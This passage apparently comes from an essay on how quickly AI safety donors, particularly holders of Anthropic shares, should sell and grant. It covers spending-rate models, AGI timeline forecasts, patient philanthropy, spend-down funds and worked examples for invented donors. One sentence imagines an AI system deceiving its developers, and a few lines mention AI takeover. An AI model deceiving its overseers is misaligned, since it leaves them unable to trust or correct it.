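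This result holds only if returns diminish separately within each year. If they depended on total spending over both years, the split would yield 3^0.3, or 1.39, and waiting would be better, at 1.52. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a year without spending greatly reduces the total benefit because the first dollars of each year do far more good than the rest. That assumption is realistic for a research group that needs to pay its staff every year, but less so for computing power, which a donor might be able to buy all at once.

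The simple model has no such yearly limit, so its fund loses less by waiting. It also gives leftover money some value, whereas Cook and Corlouer's model gives it none. The second difference clearly matters, because an earlier draft of the simple model gave leftover money no value and recommended spending a much larger fraction, sometimes everything at once. A donor who thinks money will still be useful after AGI should therefore prefer a lower rate than Cook and Corlouer's.

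The two-year example can also include timelines. Suppose there is some chance that AGI arrives after the first year and makes the second year's spending useless. The fund should then spend this much in the first year:

| Chance that year 2 is too late | Best fraction to spend in year 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 88% |

With constant returns, the fund should save everything if the chance that it has only one year left is below 50%, and spend everything if that chance is above 50%. With diminishing returns, the share it should spend rises gradually with that chance, so even a fund that is 80% sure it has only one year left should save a little.

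We therefore need good evidence for the 0.3 exponent, but there is little. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team increased its grants 3.5-fold in a year and thought each dollar did about as much good as before. With an exponent of 0.3, the average dollar would have done almost 60% less good. The field may have had a backlog of good projects, but the team's experience suggests that returns were diminishing more slowly than Cook guessed. A higher exponent makes it less important to spread the money over many years.

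### One fund or many donors?

Both models assume that one fund controls all the money. An online commenter who had modelled the problem as a game between donors reached different conclusions, and thought this assumption explained much of the difference. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider what the others will do and how they will respond. Cook replied that AI safety donors share a goal, so treating them as one fund works well enough.

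That reply is weaker now that thousands of Anthropic employees may become donors. A small donor's first dollars each year are not especially valuable, because they come on top of what larger donors give, so the choice between giving now and waiting depends on how the field's total spending changes. With an exponent of 0.3, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to total spending to the power 0.7. If total spending grows by 60% in a year, the donor's shares must return 39% (1.6^0.7 ≈ 1.39) for waiting to break even, before allowing for any chance that AGI arrives first.

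New money also arrives in bursts, while the model's money grows smoothly. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a stream of new donors and doubted it would change their recommendations much. But a big enough burst can change them completely. In the two-year example, suppose new donors bring 10 units in the second year. If the original fund spends both its units in the first year, total research is 2^0.3 + 10^0.3, or 3.23. The total is 3.11 if the fund splits its money evenly between the years, and 2.21 if it waits until the second year. Spending everything in the first year is the best plan as long as the new donors bring more than about 5.4 units.

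### What else the model leaves out

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was how it handled research that other people would do anyway. If universities and AI companies are going to solve much of the problem, the fund's spending schedule matters less. This is a greater concern for donors who expect transformative AI later, because others would have more time to do the research.

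The model also keeps the returns exponents constant, although early grants can train the grantmakers and managers who make later spending more effective. In the model, the fund cannot delay AGI. Being able to do so would be a strong reason to buy influence early.

Some readers thought the high rates must be wrong because they would force donors to lower their standards too far. One suggested that extravagant spending could damage the movement's reputation, or that donors might already have funded every project that did more good than harm. Neither problem can occur in the equations, where an extra dollar always helps at least slightly.

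The main results also leave out last-minute spending. The model can optionally include a "fire alarm", a period when the fund knows AGI is near and can spend part of its savings. Adding a six-month alarm in which the fund could spend 10% of its money raised U by 36%. Surprisingly, it also raised the recommended spending rate before the alarm.

But a commenter found that this feature's results wrongly depend on whether the user counts money in millions or billions. The best guess for the research exponent was 0.3 in ordinary times and 0.05 during the alarm. If a fund that spends $1 billion counts in millions, it gets 1,000^0.3, or 7.9, units of research in ordinary times and 1,000^0.05, or 1.4, during the alarm. If it counts in billions, it gets one unit in both cases. Cook acknowledged the error but pointed out that it didn't affect the main results.

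The 0.05 guess is also almost the opposite of MacAskill's view. At that value, doubling last-minute spending buys less than 4% more research. The guess is this low because Cook expected that only a few skilled people, perhaps inside the leading AI company, could do useful work by then. If donors can buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, the exponent should be much higher, and the fund has a stronger reason to save. Cook and Corlouer calculated their main rates on the assumption that last-minute money buys nothing, so those rates can't settle the disagreement between MacAskill and Manifund.

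### Spending that peaks late

Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the fund can convert capacity that grows, such as skills, trust and money, into direct work that soon goes out of date. Under this model, the fund should convert 5–10% of its capacity each year if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, and at most about 3% if the median is later.

In every case, the heaviest conversion begins after the most likely year for AGI. A commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it disproved the model.

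Much of this is due to the forecast's log-normal shape, which puts the most likely year well before the median. Cook and Corlouer's long forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2075. Its most likely year is about 2033, but it gives only a 17% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. A fund that planned its greatest effort for 2033 would probably be too early.

A more serious problem is that this kind of distribution gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. According to the paper itself, a forecast with more weight on those years would raise the initial spending rate.

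Donors can follow the low spending rates in this second model and still make many grants, because training a researcher uses up money but adds to the stock of skills, so it counts as investment. A rough version of the simple model, made in response to a reader's question about labour, gave a similar result. With a 2050 median, the field should put all its effort into expanding until 2050 and only then start using about 30% of its labour each decade on research. A donor who followed that advice could still make large grants for training this year.

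### The fortune that disappeared

Cook and Corlouer published their results on 24 October 2022. Using estimates from 6 October, they counted $32.3 billion of wealth among effective altruism's donors, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication.

Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the total was $15.3 billion. If the same fraction had been meant for AI safety, the fund would have started with about $1.9 billion instead of $4 billion. The 20% growth rate came from comparing the total including his fortune with an estimated $10 billion in 2015. Without his fortune, growth was about 6% a year.

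Both corrections lower the recommended rate. With a smaller starting fund, the model recommended saving more, to build up enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Slower growth also reduced the rate, although spending still outpaced the fund's growth in those tests. The true starting figure was within the paper's 90% range, so the stated uncertainty was reasonable. But one person's bankruptcy had changed two of the most important inputs at once, and AI safety money now depends heavily on the price of a single company's shares.

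### What today's money would change

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a much richer fund should spend at a higher rate. With ten times as much money, the fund could afford to reach the steep part of the curve immediately, so it spent much faster, and U rose from 0.32 to 0.67.

The earlier guess that Anthropic's owners might provide $105 billion for AI safety is 26 times the 2022 figure. Even the more cautious $30 billion used earlier is more than seven times as much. The same percentages therefore mean very different amounts:

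| Spending rate | With $4 billion | With $30 billion | With $105 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2 billion a year | $1.5 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 12% | $0.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 35% | $1.4 billion | $10.5 billion | $36.8 billion |

At the growth rate assumed earlier, the field can use about $2.6 billion in 2027, so most of these amounts would be too much for it. The model doesn't include this limit, so a donor with billions should probably treat its rates as a target to reach over several years, and until then give only as much as the field can use.

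Faster growth also raised the recommended rate, but only because growth in the model was certain. A fund that spends 20% of its money because it expects 20% growth will shrink quickly if its shares fall instead, as Anthropic's did in the week after the listing.

### Which timeline should a donor enter?

The 2022 table needs adjusting because four years have passed. Its columns are for median dates 8, 18 and 28 years away, which now means 2034, 2044 and 2054. Current forecasts range from well before 2034 to nearly 2054.

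The later estimates include Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May that asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, said 2047.

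Because of that condition, the typical expert's probability of AGI is closer to 40% than 50% by 2050, and about 20% by 2039.

But AI could transform the world before it meets that definition. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. A donor worried about that kind of change should enter a date earlier than 2050. Some of the panel's near-term forecasts also looked too slow almost immediately. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models.

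People close to the leading companies expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by then. These answers are hard to reconcile with a median of 2050 for AGI, although they aren't AGI dates themselves. The staff see the newest systems before outsiders do, but their optimism, like their confidence in the shares, partly reflects who joins an AI company.

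The shortest prominent AI timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 there will be AI that an AI company would choose over the best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

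Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this shows only that AI is speeding up AI research, and that surpassing experts in every field may require data that is slow to collect. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In estimates based on benchmarks, the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found.

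These objections are good reasons to doubt a date of 2027, but not to return to 2050. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2013 for delaying most giving, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

A spending model needs the date after which grants stop helping, so a donor can't simply copy in any of these dates. Grants could stop helping several years after AI matches human researchers, or before then if the outcome is settled early. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume progress is as fast as technically possible. Suppose a donor accepts a 50% chance of AI that matches human researchers before 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance that governments or companies deliberately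 delay it past then. The donor would enter a 35% chance in the model (50% × 70%).

Forethought recommends that a donor unsure whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or 2050 weigh each date by both its probability and what the donor could achieve if it were right, rather than plan for 2050 just because it leaves more time to make a difference. Cook and Corlouer's objective already includes both factors, and it rarely favoured saving for a late arrival when an early one was more likely. In the exception they illustrate, the chance of success is only 0.1% today but could rise steeply in the next few decades, and the discount rate is low. Research also had to be a good substitute for influence, which becomes more expensive over time.

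Forecasts also change quickly enough to make a ten-year schedule out of date within months. In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Among the forecasters that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks, nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A fund that uses one of these models should therefore recalculate its spending rate at least once a year and avoid investments or promises that would stop it from changing that rate.

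## Should a fund spend itself out or last?

A fund's yearly spending rate also determines how long it lasts. A spend-down fund plans to give everything away by a set date. An endowment keeps its capital and gives from the returns, so it can in principle last forever.

A fund that spends itself out and one that lasts can grant at the same rate at first. Suppose a spend-down fund grants an equal number of shares every year for 20 years. In the first year it grants 5% of its shares, which is also a common rate for an endowment. But in its last four years it grants a quarter of its remaining shares, then a third, then half, then all of them, while the endowment still grants 5% a year.

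A fund can also spend most of its money by a set date and keep a reserve for a late emergency. For example, an AI company might discover that its newest system had been deceiving its developers, and outside researchers might need money within days to study it. Or another large funder might collapse, as FTX did. A crash in AI shares could cause such a collapse, so the reserve should be in assets that keep their value when AI shares fall.

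### The case for patience

Philip Trammell's work on patient philanthropy makes the strongest general case for lasting funds. Most people want benefits sooner simply because they are impatient, so borrowers pay extra to have money now, which raises interest rates. Trammell argues that a donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can earn that extra return by waiting.

Economists often write the interest rate as r = δ + η × g. Here δ is the part due to impatience, g is the growth of people's consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 2%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 5%. Doing the same amount of good costs about 3% more each year (η × g), because people get richer and need the help less. The donor's money grows by 5% a year, so it can do about 2% more good for each year the donor waits, or about seven times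 as much after a century.

The 80,000 Hours podcast gives two further reasons to wait. People may know far more about doing good in 200 years, and some later moment is likely to be more pivotal than the present. The economist Eva Vivalt similarly thinks it unlikely that today offers the best combination of knowledge and opportunity, though donors may fail to recognise the best moment when it comes.

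Even on its own terms, the argument fails if the cost of doing good rises faster than the fund grows. In an example from *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a fund reaches $8.68 trillion in 2126, but saving a life in the poorest countries then costs $7.5 million. The fund saves about 1.16 million lives, 36% fewer than if the donor had given the money away immediately. These figures imply that the fund starts with about $10 billion and earns 7% a year, and that saving a life costs about $5,500 today. The cost therefore grows more than 1,300-fold while the fund grows nearly 870-fold. The example assumes that the poorest countries catch up to about half of the world's average income, which is far from certain.

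Several of Trammell's premises fail if timelines are short. The fund may have only a few years to grow, and nobody knows whether courts will still enforce its claim to its shares after transformative AI arrives. Donors with short timelines also believe they are living at the pivotal moment, which Trammell treats as unlikely.

Trammell's own advice then favours spending. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a crisis that patient donors should sit out, because governments and impatient donors were already willing to spend on it. Trammell would have patient donors wait until they are richer, or until a crisis has unusually long-lasting effects. An AI takeover could affect everyone who lives after it, so a patient donor who thinks one is possible within a few years has a good reason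 to stop waiting.

High returns could still justify some delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that grants stop mattering. The donor would need a return of about 11% a year to make up for that, so 2% would not be enough. But if lab shares grew 40% a year and the usefulness of a dollar otherwise stayed the same, waiting would be better at any yearly chance below about 29%. For a donor with lab shares, the argument for waiting depends much more on how long such growth lasts than on other people's impatience.

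### Two funds over four years

Suppose two funds each start with $10 billion of lab shares, which gain 40% in value each year. Both make their grants at the start of the year. One is an endowment that grants 5% of its value each year, and the other spends itself out by granting a quarter of its original shares each year for four years. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Endowment's grants | Left in the endowment | Spend-down fund's grants | Left in the spend-down fund |
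|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 12.64 | 3.50 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 16.80 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 22.35 | 6.86 | 0 |
| Total | 3.23 | | 17.76 | |

If transformative AI arrives just after the fourth year's grants, the endowment has given away $3.2 billion and still has $22.4 billion, more than twice what it started with. If AI arrives just before those grants, the endowment has $23.5 billion unspent and the spend-down fund has $6.9 billion. A spend-down fund therefore avoids leaving money unspent only if its deadline falls before transformative AI arrives.

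Whether the endowment has wasted its $22.4 billion depends on how much good the money can do after the four years. If each leftover dollar does 65% as much good as a dollar granted during those years, the two funds do equally well. MacAskill, who expects money to be most useful during an intelligence explosion, would probably put the percentage much higher. If the leftover money is useless, the spend-down fund does better even if its grants do only a fifth as much good per dollar as the endowment's.

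If AI takes longer to arrive and the growth continues, the endowment's total grants overtake the spend-down fund's in the ninth year. By then the shares have grown nearly 15-fold, about the same gain as in the optimistic forecast for Anthropic.

The spend-down fund would also struggle to use its money well in the first two years. If capacity grows as assumed earlier and existing funders keep giving $1.6 billion a year, the AI safety field would have room for about $1 billion more in 2027, $2.5 billion in 2028, $5 billion in 2029 and $8.9 billion in 2030. A fund that granted those amounts would give away $17.3 billion and have about $4 billion left. But half of its giving would come in the last year, so it would lose more if AI arrived early.

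A reserve also has a cost. Suppose the spend-down fund sells a fifth of its shares at the start and keeps the $2 billion in cash. Its regular grants fall by about $3.6 billion over the four years. If there is a 20% chance of an emergency, and the fund otherwise grants the reserve normally at the end, the reserve is worth holding only if a dollar spent in the emergency does at least about five times as much good as a dollar of normal grants. If the shares grow only 10% a year, that threshold falls to a little less than two times. Reserves are therefore most attractive to donors who doubt that their shares will keep rising fast.

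### What the largest funds have said

The OpenAI Foundation held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has committed $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience and curing diseases, but Newsday reported that it gave no time frame. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor (2026), doesn't give one either.

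In that March statement, Taylor expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, with some of that counting towards the $25 billion. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If approvals count as investment, the foundation met its target early.

But $1 billion is only 0.6% of $167 billion. At that rate, the $25 billion commitment would last 25 years. If the foundation doubled its spending every year, it would use up the money in the fifth year. The commitment covers only 15% of the stake, which would gain almost $12 billion a year if it grew at an ordinary 7%. The essay on unhobbled donors notes that OpenAI has called the foundation the "largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's growth, and takes this as a sign that the foundation will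 behave like an endowment. That seems a reasonable reading of its spending so far, though the foundation started 2025 with only $14 million and has had little time to hire staff.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for its grants either. In its announcement, Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly, and gave AI's effects on workers as an example. Money for people who lose their jobs to AI may be most useful after transformative AI arrives, so the fund has a better reason to wait than one meant to prevent an AI takeover.

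Donor-advised funds (DAFs) have no required payout either, as Canelakes noted, so each donor sets the timing.

It is hard to tell from one year of grants whether a fund is designed to spend itself out or last. According to the essay on unhobbled donors, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, reportedly has an endowment of several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. If the endowment is $300 million, the institute paid out 10% of it, and repeating that $30 million payout every year at a 7% return would exhaust the money in less than 20 years, whereas a $600 million endowment with the same return could support those payments forever.

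The Gates Foundation, by contrast, plans to close in 2045. In *The Gates Foundation and timescales for philanthropy*, Davies discussed Bill Gates's announcement that he would give away 99% of his wealth and spend down the foundation over 20 years. A safety fund that copied this schedule and granted an equal number of shares each year would still hold four fifths of its shares after four years. That could suit a donor who expects transformative AI around 2050, but it would be too slow for one who expects it in 2030.

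A later episode of Davies's podcast, Philanthropisms, covered whether foundations spend down because of urgent needs or worries about philanthropists' power, and how creating a fund with a limited life differs from converting a perpetual one. A new fund has an advantage because donors can set its closing date before staff and grantees come to depend on it. Much of the Anthropic money is still at that stage.

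### What waiting does to donors and trustees

Donors' commitment to giving can weaken during a long wait. A donor with a 5% chance each year of losing interest has a 40% chance of losing it within ten years. The shares would have to grow by two thirds over that time to offset this risk. Commitment may also weaken gradually, as a donor buys a larger house, has children, or decides that half of the promised money would be enough.

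*Saving vs. Donating* proposes an account that would keep the money invested, pay the saver 4% a year, and eventually donate the rest. Its author wanted both to save and to donate, but didn't "fully trust" their future self to give later. The idea came from only about half an hour of thought. Still, some people do put off donating because they want financial security, and an income from the money could make them more willing to commit it.

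Committing the money doesn't stop other people from redirecting it. The essay on unhobbled donors raises the concern that the OpenAI Foundation's board is too similar to the company's, and predicts that the foundation will avoid work that would affect OpenAI's position. It also predicts that easier spending, such as on life sciences and community programmes, will come first. The foundation's staff may prefer an institution that lasts, since spending all the money would end their jobs.

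In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board. His appointment may speed up the foundation's grants. He expects transformative AI very soon, which gives him a strong reason to press for this, though he is only one member of the board.

Owning the shares can also distort a fund's judgement about which grants to make. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation considers a $10 million grant to campaign for a safety law that would lower OpenAI's value by 5%. The law would cost the foundation about $8.4 billion, or 840 times the grant. Its trustees might still make the grant, but they would have an unusually strong reason to find fault with the campaign. Selling the shares would remove this conflict, and the fund would not have to make its grants any sooner.

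### Can a fund bind itself?

Forethought suggests that donors could irrevocably give their money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This offers stronger protection than a DAF, because the constitution could require a closing date, trustees who own no lab shares, and outside reviews of the grants.

The founding document must also allow for new information. If it only allowed grants to human researchers, it could prevent the foundation from buying AI labour in 2030. If it required only that the money "benefit humanity", the trustees could spend it on almost anything. A compromise might be to fix the purpose and the deadline but let trustees choose the methods. Who appoints the trustees would then matter a lot, because a foundation whose trustees choose their own successors could drift from its purpose just as a donor can.

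Fixed payout rules are simpler to enforce. Bridgespan's *Slow Philanthropy* proposes payout requirements for DAFs, and US private foundations already have to distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. A 5% minimum would force grants from some idle accounts, but it would do little for a donor who expects transformative AI soon. In the worked example, the endowment followed a 5% rule and still more than doubled its money.

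A rule based on the remaining time works better. The fund could grant one quarter of its shares when it has four years left, one third of the rest when it has three, and so on. It could adjust the deadline each year as forecasts change. To stop trustees from extending the deadline every year out of habit, the rules could require a large majority to extend it but only a simple majority to shorten it.

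The amount granted would still rise and fall with the share price, unless the fund sold enough shares in advance to cover the next two years of grants.

A fund could set triggers for paying out money faster if AI progress accelerates. For instance, it might double its grants when independent tests show that AI can complete month-long research projects, and release its reserve when AI systems do most of the research at a leading company. It would need to choose these triggers in advance, because trustees who own lab shares might otherwise find reasons to dismiss the evidence.

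Measuring AI progress is hard, though. If benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete 33-fold, as Naam's comparison suggested, and that length doubles every four months, a trigger based on them would fire about 20 months early, which is nearly half of a four-year spending plan. A fund could limit the harm from a false alarm by using several measures and releasing part of the money as each one passes its threshold, instead of releasing everything on a single test.

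A trigger might fire only six months before transformative AI arrives. To use the money in time, the fund would already need to have chosen grantees, agreed contracts for computing power, and decided who could approve payments within a day. A fund that keeps a reserve therefore has to do some of its preparation years before the emergency.

Triggers for slower progress would be sensible too. If AI hasn't passed an agreed threshold by 2029, the fund could spread its remaining money over a longer period. Without such a rule, a deadline based on an alarming forecast from 2026 could force the fund to close long before the most important work begins.

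### Spending badly to meet a deadline

A deadline can make a fund's staff approve grants they would otherwise reject. In the four-year example, the spend-down fund must give away $6.9 billion in its last year, more than four times what the whole field receives in 2026. If good projects can use only $4 billion of that, the staff must either lower their standards or miss the deadline.

Bad grants can harm good organisations as well as waste money. If the fund spent the extra $2.9 billion on large salaries at weak organisations, better groups might have to raise their own pay or lose researchers to them. The fund would then have done better to keep that money, even if there was a good chance it would never be useful again.

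Another problem arises if the fund runs out before transformative AI arrives. Organisations that expanded to use $6.9 billion in the fourth year would have to find new donors or lay off staff in the fifth. The fund could make its last grants cover several years, which would give them time to shrink or raise money elsewhere. But if AI arrived a year after the fund paid out a three-year grant, most of the money would still be unspent in the grantee's account.

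A fund can avoid the worst of this by setting both a deadline and a standard that every grant must meet. Any money left at the deadline could go to another funder with more staff or a longer horizon, so the trustees would have no reason to approve bad grants to empty the account. The donor should choose that funder early enough to check whether it can use the money well.

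## How does the answer differ between kinds of donor?

How quickly a donor should sell and grant depends on how much they have, what they have already committed and when they can sell. Consider four invented donors, with Anthropic shares valued at the listing price of $83:

| Donor | Holdings | Decisions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $10 million of shares in a donor-advised fund (DAF), three quarters of it from the company's match, locked until May 2027 | Selling and granting |
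| Co-founder | $20 billion of shares, 80% of them pledged, and $280 million in cash | Committing, selling and granting |
| Small donor | $60,000 of savings meant for AI safety, and no lab shares | Committing and granting |
| Foundation | $18 billion of lab shares and $2 billion of bonds | Selling and granting |

### The employee

The employee can't sell before May but can spend the winter choosing grantees. Crowding matters most for this donor, because thousands of colleagues will be able to sell and give at about the same time. If donors holding the same company's shares would together give at least $1.6 billion a year at today's share price, a donor this small never breaks even by waiting.

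A reasonable schedule is to sell half the shares in May and the rest by August, then grant $6 million in 2027 and $4 million in 2028. The grants are spread over two years only because someone with a full-time job may struggle to find $10 million of good projects in a few months.

The DAF should get the ordinary market price for its shares. Pollard notes that the company matches gifts with Class N shares. These carry almost no voting rights, but they generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when an unrelated party buys them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The DAF's own rules could be a bigger obstacle. By one informal account of the 2026 staff sale, employees sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves, but a cap limited sales by their DAFs to $250 million in total. The employee should ask the sponsor now how quickly it will sell.

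The schedule would change if the employee believed that colleagues will give slowly. If colleagues give away 1% of their safety money a year instead of 10%, the shares only have to triple for waiting to break even, and many people at Anthropic probably expect them to.

### Acting before the lock-up ends

A donor who thinks a grant this winter would do much more good than one in June has three ways to act early.

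**Borrowing.** The donor borrows cash, grants it now and repays the loan after selling shares. At 8% interest, borrowing $1 million for six months costs $40,000, so it is worthwhile if the grant does at least 4% more good now than it would in six months. But the donor owes the same amount even if the shares fall. To repay $1.04 million, the donor would have to sell about 12,500 shares at $83 each, or 25,000 at half that price, before tax.

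Our employee can't do this with the DAF, because US law doesn't let donors use a DAF to pay their own debts. Borrowing suits people who also have uncommitted shares or a high salary. They would probably need collateral other than their shares, because Anthropic's contracts reportedly banned loans secured on its shares before the listing, and lock-up agreements usually ban such loans too.

In 2025, *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* described a system, which Manifund would run, where donors could swap donated shares for donated cash. In its example, Alice works at Anthropic and donates $25,000 of shares, which a donation match raises to $100,000. Dave donates $100,000 in cash and trades it for Alice's donated shares. Alice can immediately grant the cash to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, while Dave holds the shares for a later grant. If the share price falls, Dave's later grant shrinks,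 but MATS keeps its money.

Anthropic showed little interest in the plan, and the trade would have been expensive for Alice. The company's valuation has risen 25-fold since then, so Dave would now have well over $1 million to grant, even after dilution. To make up for that, Alice's early grant would have had to do more than ten times as much good per dollar as a grant made now. Dave has less reason to trade today, since anyone can buy Anthropic shares on the stock market. He would probably want a discount for taking locked-up shares, if the lock-up allowed the trade.

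Donors can also swap causes without transferring shares to each other. Suppose a donor who normally gives $500,000 a year to global health doesn't mind when her charity gets the money. She gives the $500,000 to an AI safety group this winter, and in June the employee's DAF sends $550,000 to her health charity. If the share price halves, the DAF has to sell twice as many shares to raise that amount. If the two donors had agreed on a number of shares instead, the health charity would receive half as much. Such deals are hard to enforce, so they depend on trust between people who only partly share each other's goals. The donors also need legal advice, because a donor isn't allowed to benefit personally from a DAF's grants.

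**Promises of later grants.** The employee could tell a research group in December to expect $2 million in June. The group could begin recruiting, or take out a bridge loan to pay new staff until the money arrives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that charities increasingly use these loans when government money is late. The loans can be costly, and charities often repay them within six to 12 months.

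If the promised money never comes, the charity still owes the lender. The employee can reduce that risk by promising only a small part of the account. If the DAF holds $10 million in shares, they could fall 80% and still cover a $2 million promise. An $8 million promise would no longer be fully covered after a fall of just over 20%, and the stock fell 21% in its first three sessions. Many DAF sponsors won't pay a donor's legally binding pledge, so the promise may have to be a statement of intent, which a bank is less likely to lend against.

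A crash in the donor's shares matters much less once the charity has the money. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic equity, unlike grants from FTX's Future Fund, which were clawed back.

If the delay is only five months, a modest promise is probably the employee's best option, because the employee pays no interest and keeps the shares.

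### Flexibility or a match?

The employee accepted a restriction in exchange for the match, since a DAF can't fund a 501(c)(4) group's lobbying. Another Anthropic employee, in a discussion of the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), described a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to 501(c)(3) charities, the most the company would match. This employee now thought the pledge might have been a mistake, because political giving might be worth more than the match and the tax advantages.

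The 2025 argument for selling lab shares and donating early also included advice against putting the proceeds in a DAF unless the donor was confident of funding only 501(c)(3)s, on the grounds that some policy work is far better than anything a DAF can fund, even after tax savings. Tax planning typically adds 20–40% to charitable money, according to *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think* (lincolnq, 2025), which argues that money restricted to charity is worth quite a bit less to a political donor than flexible money.

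A 40% tax gain is fairly easy to beat, because policy work only has to do more than 1.4 times as much good per dollar. A match is harder to beat. Leaving tax aside, policy work must do more than twice as much good per dollar to beat a one-for-one match, and more than four times as much to beat a three-for-one match.

Donors who don't yet know whether they will want to fund policy should also count the value of deciding later. Suppose an employee sees a 20% chance of finding, within a year, a political grant that does ten times as much good per dollar as the best charity, and otherwise expects political giving to be no better than charity. Keeping $1 million free and losing the match then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 times that of giving the $1 million to charity unmatched. A newer employee with a one-for-one match would get only 2 times that value by committing the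 money to charity now, and so should keep it free. A longer-serving colleague with the same beliefs and a three-for-one match would get 4 times, and so should take the match. If the match will still be available in a year, even the colleague should wait, because waiting is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2 times as much as giving unmatched.

Employees can split their equity between a charitable pledge and political giving. Someone with $1 million of equity and a three-for-one match can pledge half, which becomes $2 million for charities, and still have $500,000 for political work. The pledge is a mistake only if a second $500,000 of political money would have done more good than the $2 million.

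Someone whose money is already in a DAF may be able to recover some flexibility through a swap. Another donor with unrestricted cash gives to the lobbying group, and the DAF gives the same amount to a charity the other donor would have supported.

### The co-founder

Anthropic's co-founders can make their first grants before the lock-up ends. Each of the seven sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, for roughly $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together they received nearly $2 billion before tax, more than estimates of this year's total giving to AI safety. Pollard, citing the US Treasury secretary, reports that at least one will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

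For someone this rich, the field's capacity matters most. On the earlier assumptions, AI safety nonprofits have room for about $8.5 billion from 2027 to 2029 on top of what existing funders give. If the seven co-founders split all of that equally, leaving no room for employees' grants, our co-founder would grant about $140 million in 2027, $360 million in 2028 and $700 million in 2029. That totals $1.2 billion, or 7.5% of the $16 billion pledge.

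The co-founder's choices about the other 92% therefore matter more than the first grants. The pledge is revocable, so the biggest step would be to move the shares, as soon as the lock-up allows, into an independent foundation with a deadline. The foundation could then sell them over two years.

If money becomes useless once AI does most research, the unspent 92% will be wasted. A co-founder who believes this should instead grant several times faster, even though many of the projects would be weaker.

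### Selling in stages

The co-founder's pledge covers about 193 million shares. If all seven co-founders sold that many, the total would be about 1.35 billion, more than investors bought in the whole listing. Selling in stages gives the market time to absorb the shares, which is also why companies stagger their lock-ups. Even with staggering, SpaceX's first lock-up release more than doubled the number of its shares available to trade, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

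Selling in stages also reduces the risk of selling everything on a bad day. Someone who sold 120,000 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 24 November would have received $9.8 million, or $14.5 million on 3 December. Selling a fifth of them at the close on each of 19, 20, 23 and 24 November and 3 December would have raised $11.4 million.

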